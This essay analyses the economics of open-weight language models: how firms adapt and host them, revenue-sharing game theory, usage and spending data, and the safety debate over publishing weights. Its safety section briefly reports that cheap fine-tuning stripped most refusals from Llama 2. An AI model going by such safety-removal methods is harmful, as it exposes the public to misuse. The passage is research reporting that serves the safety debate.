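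In 2023 Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft compared retrieval with fine-tuning as ways to add facts to a model, and retrieval consistently did better. Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date, because a shop that changes its refund policy can replace one document without training anything. The software can also restrict its search to documents the user has permission to see, whereas a model may reveal anything in its weights to any user.

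The firm owns the documents and the index of embeddings. The retrieved passages are ordinary text that any language model can read, so the firm can change its main model without rebuilding the index. It has to rebuild the index only if it changes the small model that makes the embeddings.

A company usually gives its model standing instructions, called a system prompt. These are the easiest addition to write and the hardest to protect, because users can often get the model to repeat them. The company can copy the prompt to another model in seconds, but it then has to test the product again because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another.

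Tools are programs that the model can call, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. A competitor could copy the description of a tool that refunds Airbnb bookings, but it couldn't issue refunds from Airbnb's accounts. Tools are also fairly easy to move to another company's model if they follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it.

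### Agent software

Composer 2 uses ordinary tools to read and edit files, run commands, and search code and the web. Anysphere adds software that combines these tools and keeps the model working through a long task. For example, when Composer 2 is running out of room for text, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from the summary. Anysphere trained the model to do this well by rewarding summaries that led to good final results.

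Training the model inside the product makes the two work better together. Anysphere also runs other developers' models in Cursor, but those models were not trained to use its particular tools. Composer 2 might likewise do worse in a competitor's editor. In Teece's terms, the model and the software have become specialised assets.

| Addition | What the firm owns | Work needed for a new base model |
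|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Tuned weights, training data and tasks | Another long training run |
| Adapter | A small file and the examples behind it | A short training run |
| Retrieval | Documents and their index | Little or none |
| Prompts | The text | Testing and some rewriting |
| Tools | Connections to the firm's own systems | Mostly testing |
| Agent software | The program and records of its use | Adjustments, or retraining if the firm trained the model inside it |

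Whether a company publishes its agent software depends on what it sells. OpenAI released the source code of its Codex command-line agent in April 2025, and Google did the same with Gemini CLI that June, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. These programs send requests to closed models, so they bring in API and subscription income. Publishing the code also helps competitors. Alibaba adapted Gemini CLI for its Qwen models within a month of its release.

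Anysphere keeps its editor's code private because the editor is its main product. Developers of open-weight models do much the same with their applications. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but keeps its coding application, Muse Code, as its own product.

### Why the law lets firms keep their versions private

Someone who modifies a model released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence does not have to publish the new version. They can sell the new weights on their own terms or keep them private. Anysphere relied on the same freedom when it made Cursor, which began as a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code editor. Microsoft publishes the editor's source code under the MIT licence.

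Copyleft licences are stricter. The GPL, for example, requires people to share their changes, but only if they distribute the program. A company that runs the program on its own servers and sends customers the results has not given them a copy, so it can keep its changes secret.

The same applies to a model served through an API. Even if Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the GPL, Anysphere could have sold Composer 2 through its editor without publishing the weights.

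The Affero GPL, or AGPL, extends the GPL's duty to publish source code to anyone who lets people use a modified program over a network. Ultralytics uses it for its YOLO image-recognition models, and sells a separate licence to companies that want to keep their changes private. The leading open-weight language models have no such requirement. Their developers want companies to adopt them, and a duty to publish would drive away the companies with the most valuable private data. It might also be hard to enforce, because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights.

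A firm loses some of this protection if its product runs on the customer's phone or computer. It then has to distribute the weights, so the conditions of the licence apply and a skilled customer may be able to extract the weights. Some licences also restrict private use on a company's servers. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 does this with a revenue threshold.

### Private products on Chinese models

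Companies do not always disclose which model they started from. In November 2025, The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* reported that some users had linked SWE-1.5, a coding agent from the American start-up Cognition, to Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Cognition did not respond to the outlet's questions. Zhipu declined to comment but said it was tracking a growing number of models that others had made from its own.

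The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese base model only after an outside developer identified it. Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anysphere published a technical report on Composer 2 the same month but has kept its added training data private. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed too.

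Two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating such products in April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes the findings on Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a delivery company, reported spending at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models.

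Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Pinterest also uses a version of Qwen, tuned on its own data, for shopping assistants and chatbots. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* reports that in August Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, told investors that open models cost the company less than 8% of what it would pay for comparable closed ones. Ready was presenting the decision to shareholders, so the comparison is probably favourable, but even a much smaller saving would be attractive.

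TechBriefly's *Alibaba's Qwen 3 surpasses 600 million downloads* (2025) reports that Qwen overtook Llama in 2025 as the most-used base model for fine-tuning. People have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. That number is a poor measure of how much companies rely on Qwen, because many published derivatives are compressed copies or experiments that hardly anyone uses. A company that tunes Qwen for its own support desk has no reason to upload the result, so the count leaves out versions that handle large numbers of real conversations.

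These private versions are also difficult to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) point out that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees want the United States to depend less on Chinese technology, so they treat this as a security problem. It also gives the companies a commercial advantage, because competitors can't easily see how they made their products.

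### Fine-tuning games

If Airbnb can use Qwen for free, Alibaba needs a reason other than revenue from Airbnb to make Qwen good. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this relationship as a game between a developer and a specialist. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue from a product. The developer then builds a general model, and the specialist improves it for a particular field.

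In a simplified version, the developer builds a model of quality q₀ at a cost of q₀². The specialist raises the quality to q₁ at a cost of (q₁ − q₀)². The product's revenue equals q₁, and the developer receives a share s of it.

The specialist keeps 1 − s of the revenue from each extra unit of quality. That unit costs it 2(q₁ − q₀), so it stops when the two are equal:

q₁ = q₀ + (1 − s)/2

The developer receives s for each unit of quality and pays 2q₀ for it, so it chooses

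q₀ = s/2

Different shares have these results:

| Developer's share, s | Base quality, q₀ | Final quality, q₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the developer receives nothing, it builds nothing, and the specialist does all the work. Final quality is the same in every row only because the two firms have the same costs. An equal split gives the highest total profit because each further improvement costs more than the last, so it is cheaper for each firm to make half of them.

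Few specialists could train a foundation model as cheaply as its developer. Suppose improvements cost the specialist four times as much. If the specialist shares no revenue, its product reaches a quality of only 0.125 and it earns 0.06. It earns the most, 0.14, when it gives the developer 43% of the revenue, because the developer then builds a much better base model. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that a firm may want to share revenue even when it has all the bargaining power.

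A specialist would therefore be willing to pay for a base model if it had to, but Airbnb can use Qwen, which Alibaba has already published. In the game, the specialist and the developer bargain before the developer invests, whereas a developer that releases a model openly does so after investing and then has nothing left to withhold.

The developer can still have a reason to invest if it earns money elsewhere. Suppose a better base model also increases its cloud or chip sales, which adds b to its profit for each unit of q₀. It then chooses

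q₀ = (s + b)/2

With b at 0.6 and no share of the specialist's revenue, the developer builds a base of quality 0.3, higher than the 0.25 it would build with half the revenue and no other income. If the specialist again has the same costs as the developer, it raises the quality to 0.8 and earns 0.55, more than in any row of the table. The developer earns only 0.09, but that gives it a reason to continue. A free base model therefore depends on b, the same kind of outside income that makes a release profitable.

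Small payments from many specialists could have the same effect. If 100 specialists each sell a similar product and pay the developer 1% of their revenue, the developer again builds a base of quality 0.5, as if it had received all of one specialist's revenue. This is an argument for licences that charge only the largest commercial users.

Laufer and colleagues also find that specialists fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before they sell it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it. Anysphere is a contributor. Constantin reports that the Indian company Sarvam has faced a backlash for reselling DeepSeek's models. If Sarvam leaves them unchanged, it is a free-rider in that part of its business.

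### Whether private tuning is a lasting advantage

Competitors can't download a company's support records or its engineers' sessions, so a model tuned on them should stay better at the company's own work. But the next base model may do that work just as well without tuning.

Several specialised models have lost their lead to general ones. In March 2023 Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, which it had trained from scratch partly on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives. Later that year researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several public financial tests. In November 2023 Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get GPT-4 to 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine.

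These cases show that tuning is a weak defence when general models are acquiring the same skill. They are weaker evidence about work that depends on a company's own systems, because outsiders compared the financial models on public tests and couldn't try GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tasks.

Anysphere built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 but trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It scored 79.8% on a public programming test, up from Composer 2's 73.7%. Moonshot's base model had not changed, so the gain came from Anysphere's private work. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two programming tests, one of them Anysphere's own, for a fraction of the price.

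The two kinds of evidence fit together if a firm can reuse its material but gains less from it each time. Suppose tuning adds 15 points to a base model that scores 60, and each new base already has half of what the tuning used to add:

| Base model | Score without tuning | Score of the first tuned version | Score if the firm tunes the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 72 | 75 | 79.5 |
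| Third | 82 | 75 | 85.75 |

A firm that keeps its first tuned version falls behind the untuned third base model. A firm that tunes each new base stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to less than 4. To keep a larger lead, it needs new material, such as records of recent failures, which a company with many users can collect in its ordinary business. The simplified game omits this problem by assuming that the specialist can always add the same amount of quality, however good the base is.

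A company can also lose more time replacing a model than it loses by choosing an open one. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks.

Documents and tools should stay useful longer than fine-tuned weights, because even a better base model won't contain information about a booking that a customer changed this morning. Airbnb has kept its customer service agent fairly independent of any one model developer. The agent relies heavily on Qwen but also uses OpenAI's newest models, The Information reports.

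Anysphere will soon have to use its private material with a different base model. The company told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that the two had already worked together on that model, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor the next month. A free base model let Cursor build a competitive product as a smaller company, but it has less need for free models now that it has a rich owner.

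### Why open models reach production less often

A company can also start from a closed model, which is less work. *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two choices in another game-theoretic model. A deployer that uses an API pays the developer's mark-up on every request, while one that runs an open model itself pays only the running cost but may have to spend more on adapting the model if it is weaker.

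Suppose an open model costs 1 unit per request to run, an API charges 3, and adapting the open model to match the API's quality costs another 1,500. The open model saves 2 units per request, so it becomes cheaper after 750 requests. This helps explain why a company with as many support conversations as Airbnb would adapt an open model.

Wu and colleagues find that deployers always choose the API if the open model's quality is a fixed fraction of the closed model's, but may choose the open model if its developers improve it independently. In the first case, the closed developer's decisions also determine the quality of the free alternative. The first result looks too strong, since open models have mostly lagged behind closed ones and many companies use them anyway.

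Developers certainly try open models. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning regular use in a working product, 12 percentage points less often. The survey also asked 1,411 developers about the difficulties they had with open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
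|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complex deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Integration with existing systems | 18% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

Mozilla concludes that the gap comes from tooling rather than model capability. The table mostly supports this, because developers named poor performance less often than any other difficulty listed. Fine-tuning also ranks fairly low, and running a tuned model reliably seems to be harder.

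Infrastructure cost ranks first among the problems developers mentioned, but it does not seem to explain why some gave up on open models. Those who gave up mentioned cost about as often as those who still used open models, and were more likely to name operational problems. Larger companies presumably had more money to spend, but they were no better at getting open models into production.

The survey doesn't rule out another explanation. Open models are free to download, so developers may try them in many small experiments they never intended to turn into products. This would lower the share that reaches production even if the tools were perfect.

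Closed providers sell a more complete service. Mozilla notes that they usually include security audits, support for American health-privacy rules and an option not to retain customers' data. A company that runs an open model has to arrange these itself or hire a host that offers them. Even a firm with its own research team may prefer to pay another company to run an open model. Anysphere, for example, hired Fireworks AI for both reinforcement learning and serving.

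## What open releases earn, and for whom

When a company hires a host such as Fireworks AI to run an open-weight model, the host gets paid and the model's developer may get nothing. That is acceptable under the release condition if the developer earns enough elsewhere. Whether a developer does is hard to check, because few publish accounts and public usage figures cover only part of the market.

### Where a customer's payment goes

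OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one account. It charges a 5.5% fee when they buy credits, then bills them for each model at the price set by the company running it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that in summer 2025 OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

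At those prices, a firm that uses 100 billion tokens a month would divide its money like this (the 20% royalty is an invented figure):

| Arrangement | Customer pays | OpenRouter keeps | Outside host receives | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on another firm's machines, MIT licence | $24,265 | $1,265 | $23,000 | $0 |
| The same, with a 20% royalty | $24,265 | $1,265 | $18,400 | $4,600 |
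| Open model on the developer's own machines | $24,265 | $1,265 | None | $23,000 |
| Closed model on the developer's own machines | $196,230 | $10,230 | None | $186,000 |

Whoever runs the model has to pay for chips and electricity out of its share, so some of the money goes on to Nvidia.

A developer that hosts its own open model also has to compete on price with other hosts. Sixteen companies on OpenRouter ran DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter favours the cheaper ones by default. A licence like Kimi K3's protects the developer from some of this competition, because large hosts need the developer's agreement.

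Hosting open models has become a substantial business. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) covers the start-ups Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, whose success depends much more directly on open models than Amazon's or Microsoft's does. Fireworks had annualised revenue of more than $280 million when it raised money in October 2025. A year later it announced that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models adapted by customers, and those models are only part of its business.

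### Many tokens, little money

Nagle and Yue found that closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost roughly six times as much as open ones on average, and this price difference, combined with their share of tokens, explains their share of revenue. If customers buy 80 units at $6 and 20 at $1, closed models bring in $480 of the $500, or 96%.

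In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. Some of the $76,000 presumably went to other companies that host DeepSeek's models.

Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, yet customers paid far more for closed models, which is puzzling. One large Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests at less than a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to an open model whenever one was both cheaper and better on tests.

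That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical, that test scores measure what customers need, and that closed developers would not have cut their prices to keep them. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons customers stay with closed models.

They also calculate that, without open models, the customers already using them would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed models at least as good. These savings are fairly small because closed developers also sell cheap models. The figure excludes the value of open models for fine-tuning and research.

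Usage then moved quickly towards open models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of them. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Hugging Face announcement, puts the open-weight share of tokens there at 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier.

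Spending moved much less. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes shares of both tokens and spending. The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. The last column follows from the two shares:

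| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | More than 3 times |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | More than 9 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%.

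Customers often use cheap open models for large amounts of routine work and pay more for difficult tasks. In July, DeepSeek's models handled nearly a third of the programming tokens on Vercel's service, but Anthropic's accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending. Spending also lagged usage on OpenRouter, where customers' paid tokens grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while their spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

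Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. Kimi K3, which Moonshot built for long agent tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5. A model's share of tokens can therefore rise even if it gets no more requests.

Some open models, however, sell at higher prices. More than 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. K3's licence restricts large hosts, but GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, so licence restrictions can't explain its price. Vercel thinks both models were good enough for work that had previously gone to closed models.

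It is less clear how much of this money the developers received, because Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, regardless of what the customer paid or who ran the model.

### Why routed traffic is a biased sample

OpenRouter and Vercel attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them, which favours cheap open models. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from the developer or through a cloud provider, and ChatGPT subscriptions don't appear in the figures. Nagle and Yue therefore think OpenRouter's figures overstate the share of open models. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less.

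But these services miss a lot of open-model use, including everything companies run on their own machines. The adapted models on Fireworks alone process at least 280 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in total in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Vercel's open-weight shares count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, leaving out Qwen and every American and European model.

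The trend may be unreliable as well as the level, even though OpenRouter also attracted customers who like to switch in 2025. It handled only 7.18 trillion tokens in the corresponding week of 2025, so nearly all its current traffic is new, and some of the move towards open models may come from new kinds of customers rather than from old ones changing their minds. A single DeepSeek model accounted for 31% of all tokens in that November week, so a few large users could also have a big effect.

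The gap between usage and revenue is better established than either share, because it appears on both services and has lasted through large changes in usage.

### What developers of open models report

Company accounts cover income that routing services miss, but they rarely separate what a firm earns from its open models.

In March 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually detailed estimate of what it could earn by hosting its models. Over 24 hours, the chips that ran them would have cost $87,072 to rent, and the tokens they produced would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices. DeepSeek's actual income was much lower, because it charged less for V3 and nothing for its website and app. The estimate also leaves out the cost of research and training. Even so, it suggests that an efficient developer can make a good margin from hosting a model that anyone else may also host.

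Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus reports revenue of 191 million yuan, or about $27 million, for the first half of 2025, and a loss of 2.36 billion yuan. About 85% of the revenue came from setting up models on customers' own machines. That half-year ended just before the company released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, so the figures are weak evidence of what its best open models earn. But a developer can still sell installation and support after giving the weights away.

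MiniMax listed in the same month. It earned $53 million in revenue and lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. About 71% of the revenue came from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, and the rest came from its API and business services. MiniMax published the weights of its language models but kept these products proprietary, so it fits the non-core argument better than DeepSeek or Moonshot does.

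Alibaba's cloud business is far larger than Z.ai, with revenue of 39.8 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2025. Alibaba doesn't report how much of this came from customers who chose its cloud because of Qwen, so nobody outside the company can check whether a release brings in any customers. But a 1% rise in revenue would be 398 million yuan, more than twice what Z.ai earned in half a year. At the cloud business's margin of about 9%, that would add 36 million yuan to quarterly profit. Alibaba can therefore benefit from a release even if it brings in very few extra customers.

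Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the privately held company Mistral, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Mistral also sells closed models and services to large companies, so it is unclear how much its free models contributed to this growth.

### Which developers choose to open their models

If open release benefits some developers more than others, their choices should reflect that. Habibi compared 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to open a model.

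Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely than other for-profit developers to release models openly, which made them about as likely to do so as the non-profits. All three earn most of their money from something other than selling models, so this supports the argument that developers are more likely to release models openly when selling them isn't their core business. But with only three companies in the group, Meta's many releases could account for much of the result.

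Developers were also 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for each additional 10 points by which it led the best open alternative on the 100-point test. Once Habibi allowed for this lead, the model's score itself made almost no difference. Both the release condition and Habibi's own theory predict this.

These are correlations in a small sample, and all the models predate DeepSeek-R1. Since then, several Chinese developers have published models that were ahead of earlier open ones, which goes against the pattern.

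Habibi also tried to measure what outsiders gained from Meta's release of the first Llama in February 2023. The study compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of 4,800 programmers outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period.

Interest in language models was already growing rapidly, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama's release. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when the comparison stopped before GPT-4. Llama probably did stimulate research, but Meta gained from this only to the extent that it could use the results.

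### Estimating the gains that come later

Jamison and Yu try to estimate how much of this outside work benefits the model's developer. Their data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They measure adoption by counting the developers on Hugging Face who built on each model each month.

One analysis describes the market in two stages. A model's owner first decides how open to make it. Outside developers then choose which model to build on, based on quality, openness and running cost. The more developers choose a model, the more its owner can learn for the next one.

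Openness is the average of six scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the weights, licence, data disclosure, architecture description, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model. Qwen3-8B scores 0.92 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.42.

Part of that difference arises because models that need powerful hardware score lower on fine-tuning and running, which has little to do with what the developers published. R1 also gets half marks for its licence, although DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which should get full marks under Jamison and Yu's own rules.

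For a model of median quality, a 0.1 increase in openness is associated with a rise of about 48% in its share relative to the share of developers who use none of the 95 models. This association weakens as quality improves and becomes negative for the best models in the sample. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful to outsiders when models are strong, because those models are usually too large for them to run themselves. The scoring may also contribute to this pattern, because it counts large models as less open.

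They also find that when 100 more outside developers build on a model, its successor scores about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large gain, since the average model scores about 0.25. But the estimate is uncertain because it rests on 62 pairs of models from only five owners.

Jamison and Yu then assume that each owner chose the most profitable level of openness. At that level, a little more openness would cost the owner as much as it brings in, counting both immediate and future effects. They conclude that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost, so gains from better future models must make up the rest.

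This conclusion depends heavily on the cost, which they cannot observe. They first assume that each adopter is immediately worth 2.5 units to the owner, and find the cost that would best explain the observed openness if owners cared only about immediate benefits. They then keep that cost, estimate the adopter's immediate worth again while allowing for later gains, and get 0.03.

A simplified example shows why this is a problem. Suppose a little more openness attracts 40 adopters. If each is worth 2.5, they bring in 100, so the method infers that the extra openness also cost 100. If each turns out to be worth only 0.03, they bring in 1.2, and the method attributes the other 98.8 to future gains. If the calculation had started from 0.03, it would have put the cost at 1.2 and attributed nothing to future gains.

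Repeating the calculation until the starting value and the result agreed might have solved this, but Jamison and Yu report that the procedure was numerically unstable. They tried two other starting values. Doubling the value to 5 doubled the cost, as it should. Starting from 1 should have reduced their main cost parameter from 105 to about 42, but it fell to 0.0016, so the method does not reliably find the same solution.

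In all three cases, the adopter's estimated immediate worth was far below the starting value. Jamison and Yu take this as support for their conclusion, but it is weak support because the cost in each case also came from the starting value.

Even with a reliable cost estimate, the method could not fully separate future gains from other motives. It calculates future gains by multiplying the immediate effect on adoption by the quality of the next model and some constants. If developers that later built better models were also more open to help with hiring or reputation, the effect of those motives would look like a return from future models.

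The study's data do not include payments to developers, and every model in the sample already has public weights. The study can therefore compare more and less open releases, but it cannot explain why a firm publishes its weights at all. Its most useful evidence for later gains is the link between a model's popularity and the quality of its successor. The claim that immediate benefits cover less than half of the cost depends too much on an assumed number.

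Jamison and Yu also estimate the immediate benefit for four owners separately, using the same cost. Only Alibaba's is clearly positive, at 0.62, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business to promote. DeepSeek's is 0.38, but the plausible range is −0.19 to 1.70, so DeepSeek could be gaining more from each adopter than Alibaba, or gaining nothing.

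## Safety and law as reasons to close or to open

Jamison and Yu assume that each developer chooses the most profitable level of openness. But a developer may also withhold weights because it fears misuse, or publish them because a law rewards openness. Either motive could explain decisions that look commercial.

### The safety case for closed weights

The owner of a closed model can still control it after launch by filtering requests, noticing when thousands of accounts are working on the same attack, banning customers and withdrawing the model. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them after release.

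Guardrails on open-weight models are weak because a model learns in post-training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train it again to comply. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained adapters that cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. They used one chip and spent less than $200.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start may be more effective. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the missing material, though it could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt.

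Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He is particularly worried about biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

### What a release adds

Defenders of open weights judge a release by the risk it adds to what people can already do with textbooks, search engines and other free models. OpenAI made this comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level, and at most marginally better at biology than existing open models.

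One weakness of this way of judging is that small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise a dangerous ability by 3%, the total rise is 34%, although no developer added much on its own.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a stricter baseline. It covers "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Meta therefore cannot justify a release by pointing to an equally dangerous free model.

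Under the framework, Meta may deploy a model rated "moderate or lower", meaning that it could not substantially contribute to such a catastrophe. If deployment could contribute substantially, the rating is "high", and Meta must first add safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. A "critical" rating also restricts further development.

Meta holds open releases to a stricter standard because it assumes that attackers will fine-tune the model. In hacking, for example, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta doesn't need to run harder tests. Suppose a model solves 70% through an app but 80% after fine-tuning. Meta could offer the app at once, but before publishing the weights it would have to test the model on harder tasks, such as breaking into a network of several machines.

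Safety could have been one reason Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the model's safeguards adequate for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant, where Meta controls the surrounding software. Before publishing Muse Spark Open in October, Meta gave it more safety training and tested it under a newer framework, and the model met that framework's thresholds.

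Open models still trail closed ones in at least one dangerous ability. British and American government testers jointly found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The British institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, so keeping weights closed gives defenders some time to prepare but does not stop dangerous skills from spreading.

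### The argument about concentrated power

In the August essay published by Meta, Zuckerberg argued that the greater danger is a few companies or governments controlling the most powerful AI. In his example, a person with the only superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, making computer systems more secure than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

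Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the letter skips the intermediate case, in which many people have access but some have far more computing power than others.

Zuckerberg is less certain about biology. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents, and proposes controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new medicines. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That plan suits a closed model much better than an open one, because a developer can't take back weights it has already released.

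Recent incidents support neither side clearly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg cites a security incident at Hugging Face as evidence for openness, because the company used open models to repair its systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, adds that the incident involved OpenAI's models during an internal hacking test and did not involve open weights.

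Much of Zuckerberg's argument supports wide access, which a company can also provide through a free app without publishing a model's weights. Publishing the weights also lets people run the model without depending on its owner. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. If the weights had been published, people who had downloaded them would still have had them.

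Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, agrees that open source AI is vital to preventing concentrated power, so the concern is not just a cover for Meta's interests. But Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, told the Associated Press that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, even fully open ones.

### Separating safety from commercial interest

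A developer's stated reasons are weak evidence when safety and profit favour the same decision. Its treatment of individual components is more informative:

| Decision | Does misuse risk predict it? | Does commercial interest predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the best model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Publish small or older models only | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a base model that never learned to refuse | Yes | Yes |
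| Withhold deduplication code and data mixtures | Hardly | Yes |
| Require large hosts to reach an agreement | No | Yes |
| Add safety training before an open release | Yes | Only to avoid a scandal |

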